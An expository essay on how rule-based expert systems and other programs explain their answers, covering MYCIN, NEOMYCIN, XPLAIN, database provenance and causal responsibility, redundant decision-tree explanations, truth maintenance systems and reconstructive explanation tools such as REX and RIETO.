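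Randall Davis, who wrote the WHY and HOW commands, had already conceded the point in *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, the program that contained them. He notes that rule authors had ordered the clauses of some rules so that MYCIN would pursue certain information first. The system had no record of which rules these were. He also lists "why did you ask about that now?" among the valid questions that TEIRESIAS cannot answer.

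These gaps usually affect the course of a consultation more than its result. MYCIN normally tries all the rules for a goal, and its formula for combining supporting evidence gives the same total whatever order the evidence comes in.

Sometimes, though, the order in which MYCIN tries its rules does affect the answer. One rule applies if an organism's aerobicity is not known and the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago. It assigns .5 each to the possibilities that the organism is an obligate aerobe, which needs oxygen, and that it is facultative. MYCIN tries this rule only after all the ordinary rules about aerobicity, so "not known" means that none of them has settled the matter. If MYCIN tried the rule first, it would apply to almost any culture more than two days old. The printed rule doesn't show that MYCIN holds it back, so "not known" looks like another fact about the organism.

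### A condition that is not evidence

After its three opening conditions, Rule 535 requires that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. It then concludes that the pneumococcus (.3) or E. coli (.2) may be causing the meningitis. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and put the age condition before the alcoholism condition so that MYCIN would not ask about a child's drinking. Clancey calls the age condition a screening clause. A reader who doesn't know its purpose could easily infer that adults are at greater risk from these bacteria.

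The deletion test helps separate the two conditions. Removing the age clause leaves the conclusion and its certainty factors unchanged for a 40-year-old alcoholic. For a ten-year-old who does not drink, the user has to answer a needless question, and the rule still fails. The answer changes only for a child who drinks, because the age clause would have blocked the rule. Clancey notes that the link between age and alcoholism is uncertain and suggests giving it a certainty factor.

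Other screening clauses work the same way. MYCIN asks whether a patient has had any surgery before it asks about neurosurgery, and whether a complete blood count is available before it asks for the white cell count, which is part of it. MYCIN's developers could have written these links as separate rules, as they did in some cases, such as the rule that a patient who has had no surgery has had no cardiac surgery.

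Clancey wrote a small program to explain the 40 rules for bacterial meningitis. It first removed clauses that were for screening or only set the context, which left one condition in the vast majority of rules. MYCIN prints five conditions for Rule 535, but only the one that remained, alcoholism, is the evidence the rule is about. The program then explained that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. A reader still had to know that the pneumococcus normally lives in the throat and can travel through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

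### Why the rule is right

Another of MYCIN's rules bars prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. Clancey understood every word of it but could not see why it was correct. It is correct because the drug binds to growing bone and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. Neither fact appears in the rule, which goes straight from the patient's age to the decision, so no record of MYCIN's inferences could contain them.

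Some rules need little justification. The rule that a male patient is not pregnant is obvious, and a rule that identifies an organism by its laboratory properties relies on how biologists classify it. Rules based on causes need more justification, which has no natural stopping point. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon have to include the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people once it connects to something they already accept, such as the idea that a drug should not discolour teeth.

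Davis used a similar example, a MYCIN rule that a certain kind of bacterium may be Pseudomonas if the patient caught it in hospital. A user might ask why that is true, and the answer is that such bacteria are common in hospitals. *Explanation* accepts that a program has to stop answering successive "why" questions at some point, but MYCIN could not answer even the first.

A physician who knows the justification for a rule also knows when to break it. If an infection threatens a child's life, stained teeth may be acceptable. Clancey also describes cases of coccidioides meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where the organism lives. Unusual winds had carried it to them. A specialist who understood how the disease spreads could work this out, but MYCIN's rules could not diagnose such a case.

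To organise what was missing, Clancey placed three kinds of knowledge around Rule 543, which he calls the steroids rule. The rule shares its first three conditions with Rule 535 and adds that the patient is receiving corticosteroids, drugs that suppress the immune system. It then suggests E. coli (.4), Klebsiella (.2) or Pseudomonas (.1).

| Kind of knowledge | What it does | Content for the steroids rule |
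|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Sets the order in which to pursue goals and hypotheses | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structure | Classifies findings and diseases so that a strategy can find the relevant rules | Steroids can make a patient a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences; the bacteria in the rule are unusual causes of meningitis |
| Support | Justifies the rule | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

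MYCIN stored very little of this explicitly. Its knowledge base did not even state that E. coli is a bacterium.

### How much a replay can cover

TEIRESIAS rests on the assumption that a recap of a program's actions can explain them if it has the right level of detail. *Explanation* uses a chess program to illustrate the difficulty of choosing that level. The user would learn almost nothing if the program explained a move by printing that it "picked the best choice", but would lose track of the chess if it listed every processor operation. The recap must also cover enough of the program's operations to account for all its behaviour, and MYCIN's recaps did not always do so.

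The most serious gap in MYCIN's explanations was in the choice of drugs. Rules handled part of this, but complex LISP code did much of the search for the fewest drugs, with the fewest side effects, that would cover the likely organisms. The explanation routines could not read that code, so MYCIN could explain its diagnosis much better than its choice of treatment, even though its purpose was to recommend treatment.

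TEIRESIAS also let users leave out steps. It measured the distance covered by each rule as minus the logarithm of the rule's certainty factor, so a definite rule (1.0) counted as zero. By typing WHY 4, a user could cover about four-tenths of the distance to the top goal in one answer. In the published example, this merged three rules into a single sentence. The measure treats definite rules as obvious, although a definite rule can still puzzle the reader. Davis acknowledged that the measure ignored what the user knew.

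Davis ranked accuracy above comprehensibility, partly because he wanted the explanations to help with debugging. The chapter describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive. MYCIN generated its first eight or nine questions by a non-standard method, and because the explanations were not dressed up, users who explored those questions could come across some perplexing operations.

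### NEOMYCIN and its metarules

To remedy this, Clancey reorganised MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN. Clancey and Letsinger explain in *NEOMYCIN* that the program represents its diagnostic strategy explicitly in metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules, and keeps it separate from the medical knowledge.

One NEOMYCIN metarule is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." It doesn't mention any disease. If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up "unusual causes" in its classification of diseases and finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and Listeria. It adds these to its list of hypotheses and pursues them in turn. A low white cell count would be relevant to gram-negative rods, but the program first asks a broader question, whether the patient is a compromised host. This metarule comes after one for common causes, and NEOMYCIN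 marks that order as significant.

Because the strategy is now stored, a program can print it. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels) describes how NEOMYCIN generates explanations that state a general principle, which a student can apply to other cases.

Metarules can also omit the reasons behind them. Davis had earlier written one for MYCIN that applied to pelvic abscesses and gave some preference (.4) to rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae over rules mentioning gram-positive rods. The metarule doesn't state the underlying principle that a doctor should consider common causes first, just as the tetracycline rule doesn't mention the drug's effect on teeth.

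NEOMYCIN also has gaps, but at a higher level. It uses several metarules to choose its next question, and Clancey put them in an arbitrary order because he had no theory for ranking them. Another group of metarules favours alternatives at the same level of the disease classification over more specific ones, but that preference is only implicit. Clancey also needed many hours with the original authors to find out what the clauses in their rules were for.

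### XPLAIN and the digitalis example

Swartout concentrated on why a program's actions are medically reasonable. His Digitalis Advisor took two steps for high calcium, the 0.75 reduction and a bookkeeping entry, if the level was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously. It could describe both steps. Swartout judged that such bookkeeping confuses physicians, but he did not measure this.

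The description omits the connection between calcium and digitalis. Excess calcium increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis does the same, and together they can cause ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The programmers knew this reason but left it out of the code, as they did with the reason for the reduction before surgery.

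Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes a system that writes the Advisor itself and keeps a record of how it did so. It works as follows:

1. An automatic programmer, called the Writer, starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals. One of these is to anticipate toxicity.
2. The Writer looks for a general method of achieving that goal. It finds one that applies to any drug: if a finding and an excess of the drug can both cause the same dangerous change, reduce the dose when the finding is present.
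3. It searches a model of medical causes and effects for findings that fit, and finds high calcium and low potassium, among others.
4. It writes a separate check for each finding and saves the match that led to it.
5. It continues to refine the goals until it reaches built-in operations such as multiplication.

When the Advisor prompts for a patient's calcium level and the physician types "why?", XPLAIN uses the saved match to print an explanation that high calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity, so the program reduces the dose if calcium is high. In one published run, the calcium level was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and got 0.20.

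In XPLAIN, a developer can mark a bookkeeping step in a general method as of interest only to programmers, and every step the Writer derives from it carries the same label. Explanations for physicians omit these steps, but someone maintaining the program can ask to see them.

The search for justifications also exposed an error in the old Advisor, which treated the thyroid condition myxedema like high calcium, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. The program's trace accurately recorded how it applied this classification, but the classification was wrong. XPLAIN allows a separate dose reduction for each finding only if the effects of the findings are additive, and myxedema did not meet this requirement. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the program should handle it in a different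 part of the calculation.

XPLAIN's record is incomplete too. The system cannot explain its check that effects are additive, although Swartout concedes that this is a medical question. It prompts the developer for any numerical weights it needs, so it cannot give a medical reason for their values. Swartout had also rebuilt only parts of the Advisor.

An XPLAIN justification describes how the Writer built the program, not what the program did for a particular patient. The finished Advisor compares the calcium level with a threshold and doesn't consult the causal model, so deleting the model's link between calcium and automaticity wouldn't change its doses until the Writer produced a new version. The justification faithfully explains why the check is in the program, provided nobody has changed the program or the model since.

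### Whether leaving out a reason is unfaithful

There is a good argument that a trace omits nothing by leaving out the damage to teeth, because that damage played no part in MYCIN's reasoning. The program went directly from the patient's age to the decision, so an explanation that presented tooth damage as part of its reasoning would be less faithful, even if it taught the reader more.

The same is often true of experts. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, many could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey concluded that most of the rules were not deliberately shortened versions of longer chains of reasoning.

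The opposing argument is that an accurate trace can still mislead, because people tend to take a list of reasons as complete and assume that each item counts as evidence. For example, MYCIN might explain that a patient may have a pneumococcal infection because the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. A student who reads this may conclude that age is a risk factor. The student would then have learned something false, even though both conditions are true and MYCIN did check them.

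Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different omissions. The damage to teeth played no part in the run, so an explanation that omits it lacks a justification but can still be a faithful and complete account of what MYCIN did. The numbering of the rules determined which question came next, so an explanation of why MYCIN asked a question at that moment is incomplete without it. An explanation of the diagnosis can usually omit the numbering and still be complete.

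The age clause is harder to classify because the explanation includes the clause but not its purpose. It is more misleading than the other two because a reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Someone who wonders about tetracycline, by contrast, can see that the rule gives no reason and can look for one elsewhere. MYCIN's designers could have reduced the problem by labelling screening clauses, as XPLAIN labels bookkeeping.

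An explanation can also replace a step with something simpler, which is different from omitting it. Swartout suggested that a program could tell "white lies", as teachers do, by first describing an older and simpler version of itself. For example, an early version of the Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage if potassium fell below a threshold, while a later version reduced it more the lower the level was. Describing the fixed reduction might help a new user, but it would be unfaithful to the later program until the system corrected it. Swartout proposed that the system then explain the differences.

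### Justifications that depend on circumstances

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he and his colleagues had thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He had since come to prefer calling it a design rationale. People can give any number of rationales for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which they use the rule, and a good rationale should record what was wrong with the previous version in practice. The tetracycline rule fits this view, since the risk to a child's teeth justifies following the rule when an infection is mild but may not when it is deadly.

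Clancey also came to doubt that writing knowledge as a separate rule is enough to make it explicit. MYCIN's developers could have replaced the age clause with a rule that young children are probably not alcoholics. But MYCIN does not understand what alcoholism is, so Clancey asks in what sense the rule's meaning would be more explicit. The new rule would still help a person reading the program, which is what matters for an explanation.

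Spelling out more of the reasoning can even make a program less useful. NEOMYCIN has a metarule to ask general questions before specific ones. A more explicit version might state when to do this, for example when the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need information about both conditions, and it might not apply the rule in other situations where it would have helped.

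Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound, but he no longer thought the support for a rule could be settled once and then stored. For myxedema, a design rationale of the kind he describes would record that the old Advisor treated the condition as a sensitivity and that Swartout moved it after finding that it acts through the kidneys.

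## Facts that were used and facts that made a difference

MYCIN checked a patient's age before it asked about alcoholism, but the age rarely affected what it concluded. A trace lists facts like this in the same way as the facts that decided the answer. A small invented program that controls a laboratory door shows how the two can differ. It has three rules:

1. If a person is on the staff list and has completed the safety course, the person may enter.
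2. If a person holds a pass signed by the director, the person may enter.
3. If a person may enter and the program finds no suspension on record for them, it unlocks the door.

The program stores three facts about a researcher named Mara, who is on the staff list, has completed the safety course and holds a director's pass. When Mara arrives, the program tries Rule 1 first. The rule succeeds, so the program never checks Rule 2. If someone asks why Mara may enter, it prints "Mara is on the staff list and has completed the safety course (Rule 1)."

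This explanation is faithful, because Rule 1 and those two facts produced the conclusion. If a clerk deletes the record of the safety course, Rule 1 fails, the program moves on to Rule 2, and Mara is still allowed to enter. The program gives the same answer with a different explanation. A reader of the first explanation could reasonably have expected Mara to lose access when the course certificate expired. MYCIN normally tries every rule for a goal, so it would have listed both routes, but many logic programs stop at the first success.

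### The suspension that nobody recorded

Rule 3 depends on a fact being absent from the database. The program searches for a suspension, finds none and proceeds as if Mara had not been suspended. Logic programmers use the term "negation as failure" for treating a statement as false when the program cannot prove it. A list of the facts the program used to unlock the door would include Mara's staff status and safety course but nothing about suspensions, even though the door would stay locked if someone entered a suspension for her.

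The gap matters because a search for a suspension can fail for several reasons. Mara may not be suspended, or the director may have suspended her this morning and the office has not updated the database. A fault may also have emptied the table of suspensions, in which case the program will unlock the door for every suspended person who satisfies Rule 1 or Rule 2. The printed explanation would be the same in each case. A more careful program would log the failed search, including where and when it looked. The deletion test also needs adjusting, because a tester cannot delete a fact that isn't there and has to add a suspension instead, then check that the door stays locked.

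### Supporting sets and provenance

A supporting set is a set of stored facts and rules that is enough to derive the answer, but would not be enough if any member were removed. An answer can have several supporting sets of different sizes. The conclusion that Mara may enter has two. One contains Mara's staff status, the safety course and Rule 1, and the other contains the pass and Rule 2. An answer can still be derived after a fact is deleted if at least one of its supporting sets doesn't contain that fact. No fact about Mara is in both sets, so deleting any one of them doesn't change the conclusion. To derive that the door is unlocked, each set also needs Rule 3, and is enough only as long as nobody records a suspension.

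Database researchers study the same structure under the name "provenance". The why-provenance of an answer is a collection of sets of facts, one set for each combination that yields the answer. It excludes the rules, which are assumed to be fixed. For Mara, it is {{staff, course}, {pass}}.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced a more detailed record, the provenance polynomial, in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). They give each stored fact a letter, multiply the letters of the facts used in each derivation, and add the products. If s stands for staff status, c for the course and p for the pass, the polynomial for "Mara may enter" is sc + p.

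Setting a fact's letter to 0 and the others to 1 shows what would happen without that fact. Without the course, the polynomial equals 1 × 0 + 1 = 1, so one derivation remains. Without the course and the pass, it equals 0, and Mara may not enter. This method can test the deletion of any combination of facts without rerunning the program.

The polynomial also keeps details that why-provenance discards. If a second rule admitted everyone with a director's pass, the polynomial would become sc + 2p. If a single rule used the pass twice, that derivation would contribute p² instead of p. The why-provenance would not change in either case. However, this arithmetic does not work for Rule 3, because a suspension that nobody recorded has no letter. And because the polynomial covers every derivation the rules allow, it cannot show which one the program used.

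### Actual causes and responsibility

Mara could not enter if all her facts were deleted, but deleting them one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues deal with this problem in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010) by adapting definitions that Joseph Halpern, Judea Pearl and Hana Chockler had developed for causes in general.

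A fact is a counterfactual cause of an answer if deleting it removes the answer. It is an actual cause if some set of other facts, called a contingency, can be deleted without removing the answer, but deleting the fact as well then removes it. The pass is an actual cause of Mara's admission because she is still admitted if only the safety course is deleted, but not if the pass is deleted too. The course is also an actual cause, with the pass as its contingency.

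Responsibility measures how close a fact is to being decisive. A fact's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of facts in its smallest contingency. A counterfactual cause needs no contingency, so it scores 1. Each of Mara's three facts needs a contingency of one fact, so each scores 1/2.

Some facts score 0 even though a program used them. Suppose the door program has a fourth rule, which admits anyone who holds a director's pass and has booked in advance, and Mara has booked. If the program tries this rule first, it will give the pass and the booking as its reasons. But Rule 2 admits anyone with a pass, so no set of deletions can make the booking matter. The order of the rules changes the trace but not the responsibilities:

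| Fact about Mara | Listed if Rule 1 comes first | Listed if Rule 4 comes first | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the staff list | Yes | No | 1/2 |
| Completed the safety course | Yes | No | 1/2 |
| Holds a director's pass | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Booked in advance | No | Yes | 0 |

The actual causes are exactly the facts that appear in at least one supporting set. Meliou and colleagues prove this for conjunctive queries, which ask for several conditions joined by "and". The main idea also applies to Mara's alternative rules, provided they contain no negation. If we delete every fact outside a supporting set, the answer still follows, but it no longer follows if we then delete any fact from the set, so each fact in the set is an actual cause.

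The scores depend on which facts the investigator is willing to question. Meliou and colleagues divide the database into facts that could be causes and facts taken as given. If an auditor takes the staff list and the course records as given and asks only about passes, Mara's pass is no longer a cause, because Rule 1 already guarantees admission. The pass's responsibility drops from 1/2 to 0, although nothing about Mara or the program has changed.

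The same approach can explain a refusal by identifying which missing facts would have changed it. Someone who is not on the staff list and has neither a pass nor a course certificate would get in with a pass alone, so the missing pass has a responsibility of 1. Being on the staff list would help only if the person also had a course certificate, so the missing staff-list entry has a responsibility of 1/2.

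Meliou and colleagues' main example is a search of a film database for the genres of films directed by "Burton". The user is thinking of Tim Burton, who is known for dark, gothic films, and is surprised to see "Musical" in the results. Ten stored facts about directors and films support that answer. *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's one musical, ties for the highest responsibility score, 1/3, with the entries for three directors, Tim, David and Humphrey Burton. The user can now see that the search used only a surname. *Manon Lescaut*, one of Humphrey Burton's films, scores 1/5 because four other facts would have to be removed before the answer depended on it. For the genre "Music", which 127 facts support, a ranking would be much more useful than a plain list.

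A program can quickly find all the causes of an answer to a conjunctive query, but for some of these queries calculating responsibility is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the database grows. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) reports a similar split where several rules can produce the same conclusion, as they can for Mara.

The term "actual cause" is also easy to misread, because an actual cause need not be a fact the program used. The program admitted Mara under Rule 1 without checking the pass, yet the pass has the same responsibility as the safety course. The definition depends on the stored facts and the rules, not on the steps of a particular run. Mara can use it to work out which records to keep up to date, but only the trace shows which ones the program read.

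### When evidence comes in degrees

In a program that uses graded evidence, deleting a fact may weaken a conclusion without removing it. Suppose two MYCIN rules support the same organism with certainty factors of .4 and .7. MYCIN's combining formula, X + Y(1 − X), gives .4 + .7 × .6 = .82. Without the first rule, the certainty factor would be .7.

The first rule's contribution is harder to determine. On its own it gives .4, but removing it from the pair lowers the total by only .12. A trace that prints running totals would show a rise from 0 to .4 if the rule came first and from .7 to .82 if it came second. The final total and each rule's own factor are the same in either order, so a reader should compare the factors rather than the rises. Removing a rule has even less effect when there is other strong evidence. With a third rule of .9, the total is .982, and removing the .4 rule lowers it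 by .012.

The difference can also disappear later in a chain of rules. If a later rule requires both this organism and a finding with a factor of .6, its premise takes the lower of the two factors. That is .6 whether the organism's factor is .82 or .7, so the .4 rule affected the intermediate conclusion but not the final one.

Two weak pieces of evidence can each be decisive. In MYCIN, a rule's condition must have a certainty factor above .2 for the rule to apply. Two earlier rules that each support the condition with a certainty factor of .15 combine to give .2775, but removing either one would leave .15 and block the later rule. A fact's certainty factor is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer depended on it.

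### Decision trees that report too much

A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests, each of which depends on the result of the previous one. The tests and their results form a path, which people commonly use as the explanation. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+".

Suppose a tree decides who may enter the laboratory, following Rules 1 and 2. It first tests whether the person is on the staff list. If they are, it tests whether they have taken the safety course and, if they haven't, whether they hold a director's pass. If they are not on the staff list, it tests only for the pass. Lee is on the staff list, has not taken the course and holds a pass. The tree admits Lee and reports all three findings, although the pass alone was enough. A reader could think that skipping the safety course had helped Lee get in.

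If the tree checked the pass first, Lee's explanation would be shorter, but a staff member who has taken the course and has no pass would be told that not having a pass was one of the reasons they were admitted. No ordering avoids the problem, because if the tree starts with staff status or the course instead, some people who get in on a pass will see an unnecessary condition listed before it.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, analyse a similar function, which gives a positive answer if conditions 1 and 2 hold or if conditions 3 and 4 hold. The tree that a standard program learned for it has a path with four conditions where two are enough. They also found redundancy in a tiny tree for deciding whether to play tennis. For a humid, overcast day, its explanation lists both the humidity and the cloud, though the answer is the same for any overcast day.

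The number of unneeded facts on a decision tree's path can grow without limit. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves this for a function that is positive if at least one of m conditions holds. Any tree that computes the function correctly has to test the conditions in some order. When only the last condition tested holds, the path lists all m results, though the last is sufficient by itself.

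To measure how common this is, they trained trees on 67 public datasets with both Interpretable AI (IAI), a commercial tool designed to produce understandable trees, and ITI, an older research program. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9 per cent of those in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant condition. These paths covered 20.1 and 37.7 per cent of all possible inputs, respectively. Results varied widely between datasets. An IAI tree for rating cars had redundant conditions on 19 of its 22 paths, while one for recognising handwritten digits had none on its 61 paths. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid data was 40 steps long, though five or six features were enough to determine the answer.

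All 24 trees that Izza and colleagues took from textbooks and papers also contained at least one redundant path. In one tree, from a medical application, 13 of the 20 paths were redundant. Making a tree as small as possible does not solve the problem. In four trees from tools that search for small, accurate trees, 55 to 75 per cent of the paths were redundant.

A program can remove the surplus conditions after the tree has given its answer. It tests the conditions on the path one at a time, removing each one if those left still rule out every path to a different answer. For Lee, both paths that end in refusal require the person to have no pass, so the program can drop staff status and the course but has to keep the pass. Removing surplus conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per IAI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

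Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, treated each path of a tree as a separate rule and looked for conditions they could delete without changing the tree's predictions. They built 196 classification trees with scikit-learn, a widely used software library, but the analysis of 21 did not finish within an hour. All of the other 175 had unnecessary conditions, averaging 33 per cent of the total. Deleting one of these conditions makes a rule cover more cases, but other rules already gave those cases the same answer. For IAI, 135 of 177 trees had such conditions, which averaged 10 per cent. These figures count conditions, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier percentages of paths. Trees that predict numbers had almost no redundancy of this kind, because two paths rarely predict exactly the same number.

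The 2025 study also found the opposite fault, explanations that contain too little. In some rule sets, unlike in a tree, two rules with different answers can apply to the same case, so the program needs a way to choose between them. The rule behind the answer then doesn't guarantee that answer on its own. With Boomer, a program that combines many rules to improve accuracy, an average of 99 per cent of pairs of rules with different answers could conflict in this way.

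Even two decision trees that always agree can give different reasons. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) examined trees that predict whether people will be arrested again within two years of leaving prison, using the COMPAS dataset. On average, about 12,785 trees came close to the best achievable score, but only about 2,135 of them differed in their predictions. The rest duplicated another tree's decisions, often with the questions in a different order, so the reasons a person received could depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent trees.

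McTavish and colleagues propose converting the tree into a short logical formula whose conditions have no set order. The formula can admit someone who holds a pass even when their staff status is unknown, whereas a tree that begins with staff status cannot proceed. They call the formula "faithful" only in the sense that it makes the same predictions as the tree. If the program still runs the tree, the path it takes through the tree remains the accurate record of what it did.

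An explanation can leave out redundant conditions and still be faithful, provided that the remaining ones come from the path. The tree tested Lee's pass, and the result led it to admit Lee. It admits Mara, however, after testing staff status and the course. Her pass would also have been sufficient, but the tree never tested it, so the explanation should not include it. Izza and colleagues avoid this error in their 2022 paper by choosing only from conditions on the path.

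### Records that a program uses to revise its beliefs

In a truth maintenance system, the program itself depends on the record of reasons, whereas in the systems described so far the record mainly serves the reader. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a component that stores the justifications for a program's beliefs and uses them to work out what the program should still believe when something changes. A "belief" here is a stored statement that the program currently accepts, and a "justification" is a recorded reason for accepting it, whether or not it is a good argument.

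Doyle (1978) explains in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* that each belief can have several justifications. A typical justification is valid when the program believes every statement on one list and none of the statements on another. A statement is "in" if it has a valid justification and "out" if it has none. "Out" does not mean false, because the program may have no reason to believe the statement.

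For the laboratory door, the system could store these justifications:

| Belief | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| Mara may enter (first justification) | On the staff list; completed the course | None |
| Mara may enter (second justification) | Holds a director's pass | None |
| The door should unlock | Mara may enter | Mara is suspended |

The missing suspension now appears in the record by name, so an explanation can include it. If someone enters a suspension, the system marks the last belief as out.

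The system also selects one valid justification for each belief as its current support, and in effect it carries out a deletion test whenever someone withdraws a fact. Suppose the first justification currently supports the belief that Mara may enter. If a clerk withdraws the course record, the system finds that the second justification is still valid and switches to it, so Mara may still enter. If the clerk withdraws the pass too, the system no longer holds that belief or the belief that the door should unlock.

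Another justification is not always enough, because beliefs can support each other in a circle. In Doyle's example, a program derives y = 3 from x + y = 4 and x = 1. It then withdraws x = 1, but receives y = 3 from another source and uses it to derive x = 1 again. If it later loses that source, x = 1 and y = 3 each still have a recorded reason, which is the other belief. Doyle's system would give up both, because it requires well-founded support, a non-circular chain of justifications that leads back to the program's premises and assumptions.

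The records also help when the system reaches a contradiction. The system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, notes that they cannot all be true, and withdraws one. It ignores assumptions that played no part. However, it treats everything else as correct, so a wrong entry in the database could lead it to withdraw a true assumption.

The program acts on these records, so an error in them can affect its behaviour as well as its explanations. If the justification for unlocking the door left out suspensions, the door would unlock for suspended staff, and someone would probably notice.

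Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, prefers the name "reason maintenance" to "truth maintenance" because it is less deceptive. Doyle's system ensures that beliefs fit the recorded justifications, but not that they are true or even logically consistent. It can hold both that the door is locked and that it is unlocked, if each belief has a valid justification and nobody has told the system that they conflict.

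The same justifications can also permit more than one set of beliefs. Suppose a program assumes that Mara is at work unless it believes she is at home, and that she is at home unless it believes she is at work. It can settle on either belief and give a well-founded reason for it, but that reason doesn't explain why it didn't settle on the other. Doyle wanted the system to change as few beliefs as possible when it had to revise them, but the working version only approximated this.

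The program's current support for a belief may also differ from the support it first used. After the clerk withdraws the course record, the program will cite the pass as its reason for admitting Mara, although it originally relied on the course. This explanation accurately describes why the program holds the belief now, but not how it first reached it.

The system also has to rely on the justifications that the rest of the program gives it. If Program B submitted Rule 009 as its justification for Neisseria, the system would record that rule even though the answer came from a table.

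## Sound arguments that the system never followed

Rule 009 is a good argument for Neisseria even when Program B prints it. A bacteriologist could check the rule against the organism and accept the answer without knowing that Program B took the name from a table. Program B's explanation is a reconstruction, meaning a separate process built it after the answer instead of reading it off a trace. Some researchers have chosen to build reconstructions because they expected them to help users more than a trace would. Many modern logic programs also explain their answers this way, because a record of their search would mean little to most users.

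### A second line of explanation

In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Wick and Thompson treated explaining an answer as a complex problem in its own right. In their longer paper, *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they argued that a trace suits the engineers who maintain an expert system far better than the people who use it. To help users, an explanation often has to reorganise the system's reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (1994), Wick distinguished the line of reasoning, which the expert system follows, from the line of explanation, which a second program puts together afterwards.

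Wick and Thompson's second program is called REX. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it works:

1. REX receives cues from the expert system, which are items that the system used or inferred in the case. A set of constraints determines which cues get through.
2. It matches these cues to a high-level description of the field. The description lists possible moves from one hypothesis to another, with the cues and goals that each move requires.
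3. Using a separate store of explanatory knowledge, it searches backwards from the expert system's conclusion for a chain of moves that the cues support. The search ends when it reaches a starting point with no hypothesis.
4. It arranges the chain as a story that runs from the data to the conclusion, and fills in sentence templates to produce the text.

Southwick's car program, for example, inferred a clogged fuel filter directly from a spluttering engine. Using those two items as cues, REX could add from its own store that a clogged filter keeps petrol from the carburettor and that an engine short of petrol splutters. The car program would have supplied the conclusion but not these intermediate steps.

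Wick defends this freedom by pointing out that human experts do the same. They forget many details of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook material. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, add that people skip steps and sometimes bring in arguments that had no part in finding the solution. This shows that reconstruction is common, but not that listeners learn how the expert reached the answer. Clancey's physicians, who followed rules they could not justify, are a reason to doubt that they do.

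Reconstruction also lets engineers choose a reasoning method that is too complicated for users to follow, because the explanation can substitute a simpler one.

Moore and Paris's fidelity requirement rules this out, since REX draws on knowledge that the expert system does not use. The requirement matters because such an explanation can hide a faulty rule. For example, the car program could have a rule that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter whenever the car is red. A red car comes in with a spluttering engine and a filter that really is clogged. If REX's description of the field does not mention colour, REX ignores that cue and produces the story about petrol. The driver now has a correct diagnosis and a good reason to believe it. The next red car has a flat battery, and the program again diagnoses a clogged filter. REX might fail to find a story for that car, which would at least be a warning,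 but anyone who had read the trace for the first car would already have known about the faulty rule.

Wick also suggests letting explanations influence the answer. A reconstructive program could work out how each of an expert system's hypotheses might have arisen, and the system could raise its confidence in those that several methods support. The reconstructed argument would then help produce the answer, so an explanation that cited it could be faithful.

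### A tool that ignores the trace

REX can follow the trace more or less closely. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes RIETO, a tool that does not use the trace at all. Kühn and Birk built RIETO at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, to explain plans for a lathe, a machine that turns a piece of metal against a cutting tool. A plan specifies the order of the cuts and the tool, speed and depth for each one.

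In a published session, a user asks why the tool for the second cut has an insert (the cutting tip) of size 15. RIETO replies with a recommendation to use a square insert of size 15 for cuts with a medium chip section. When the user asks where this comes from, RIETO gives the title of a basic textbook on lathing.

To answer such a question, RIETO collects the rules and recommendations about insert size and keeps those whose conditions hold for the workpiece. It then selects the ones that agree with the plan as a whole and prints the most specific. It does not check whether the planning program used that recommendation.

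Program B's matching routine works much like RIETO, but it can only produce arguments for the answer. If all the applicable recommendations favour a different value, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the plan and lists those recommendations. A user can also propose another value and see the arguments for and against it. RIETO needs only a plan and the knowledge base, so it can also assess plans that a person wrote.

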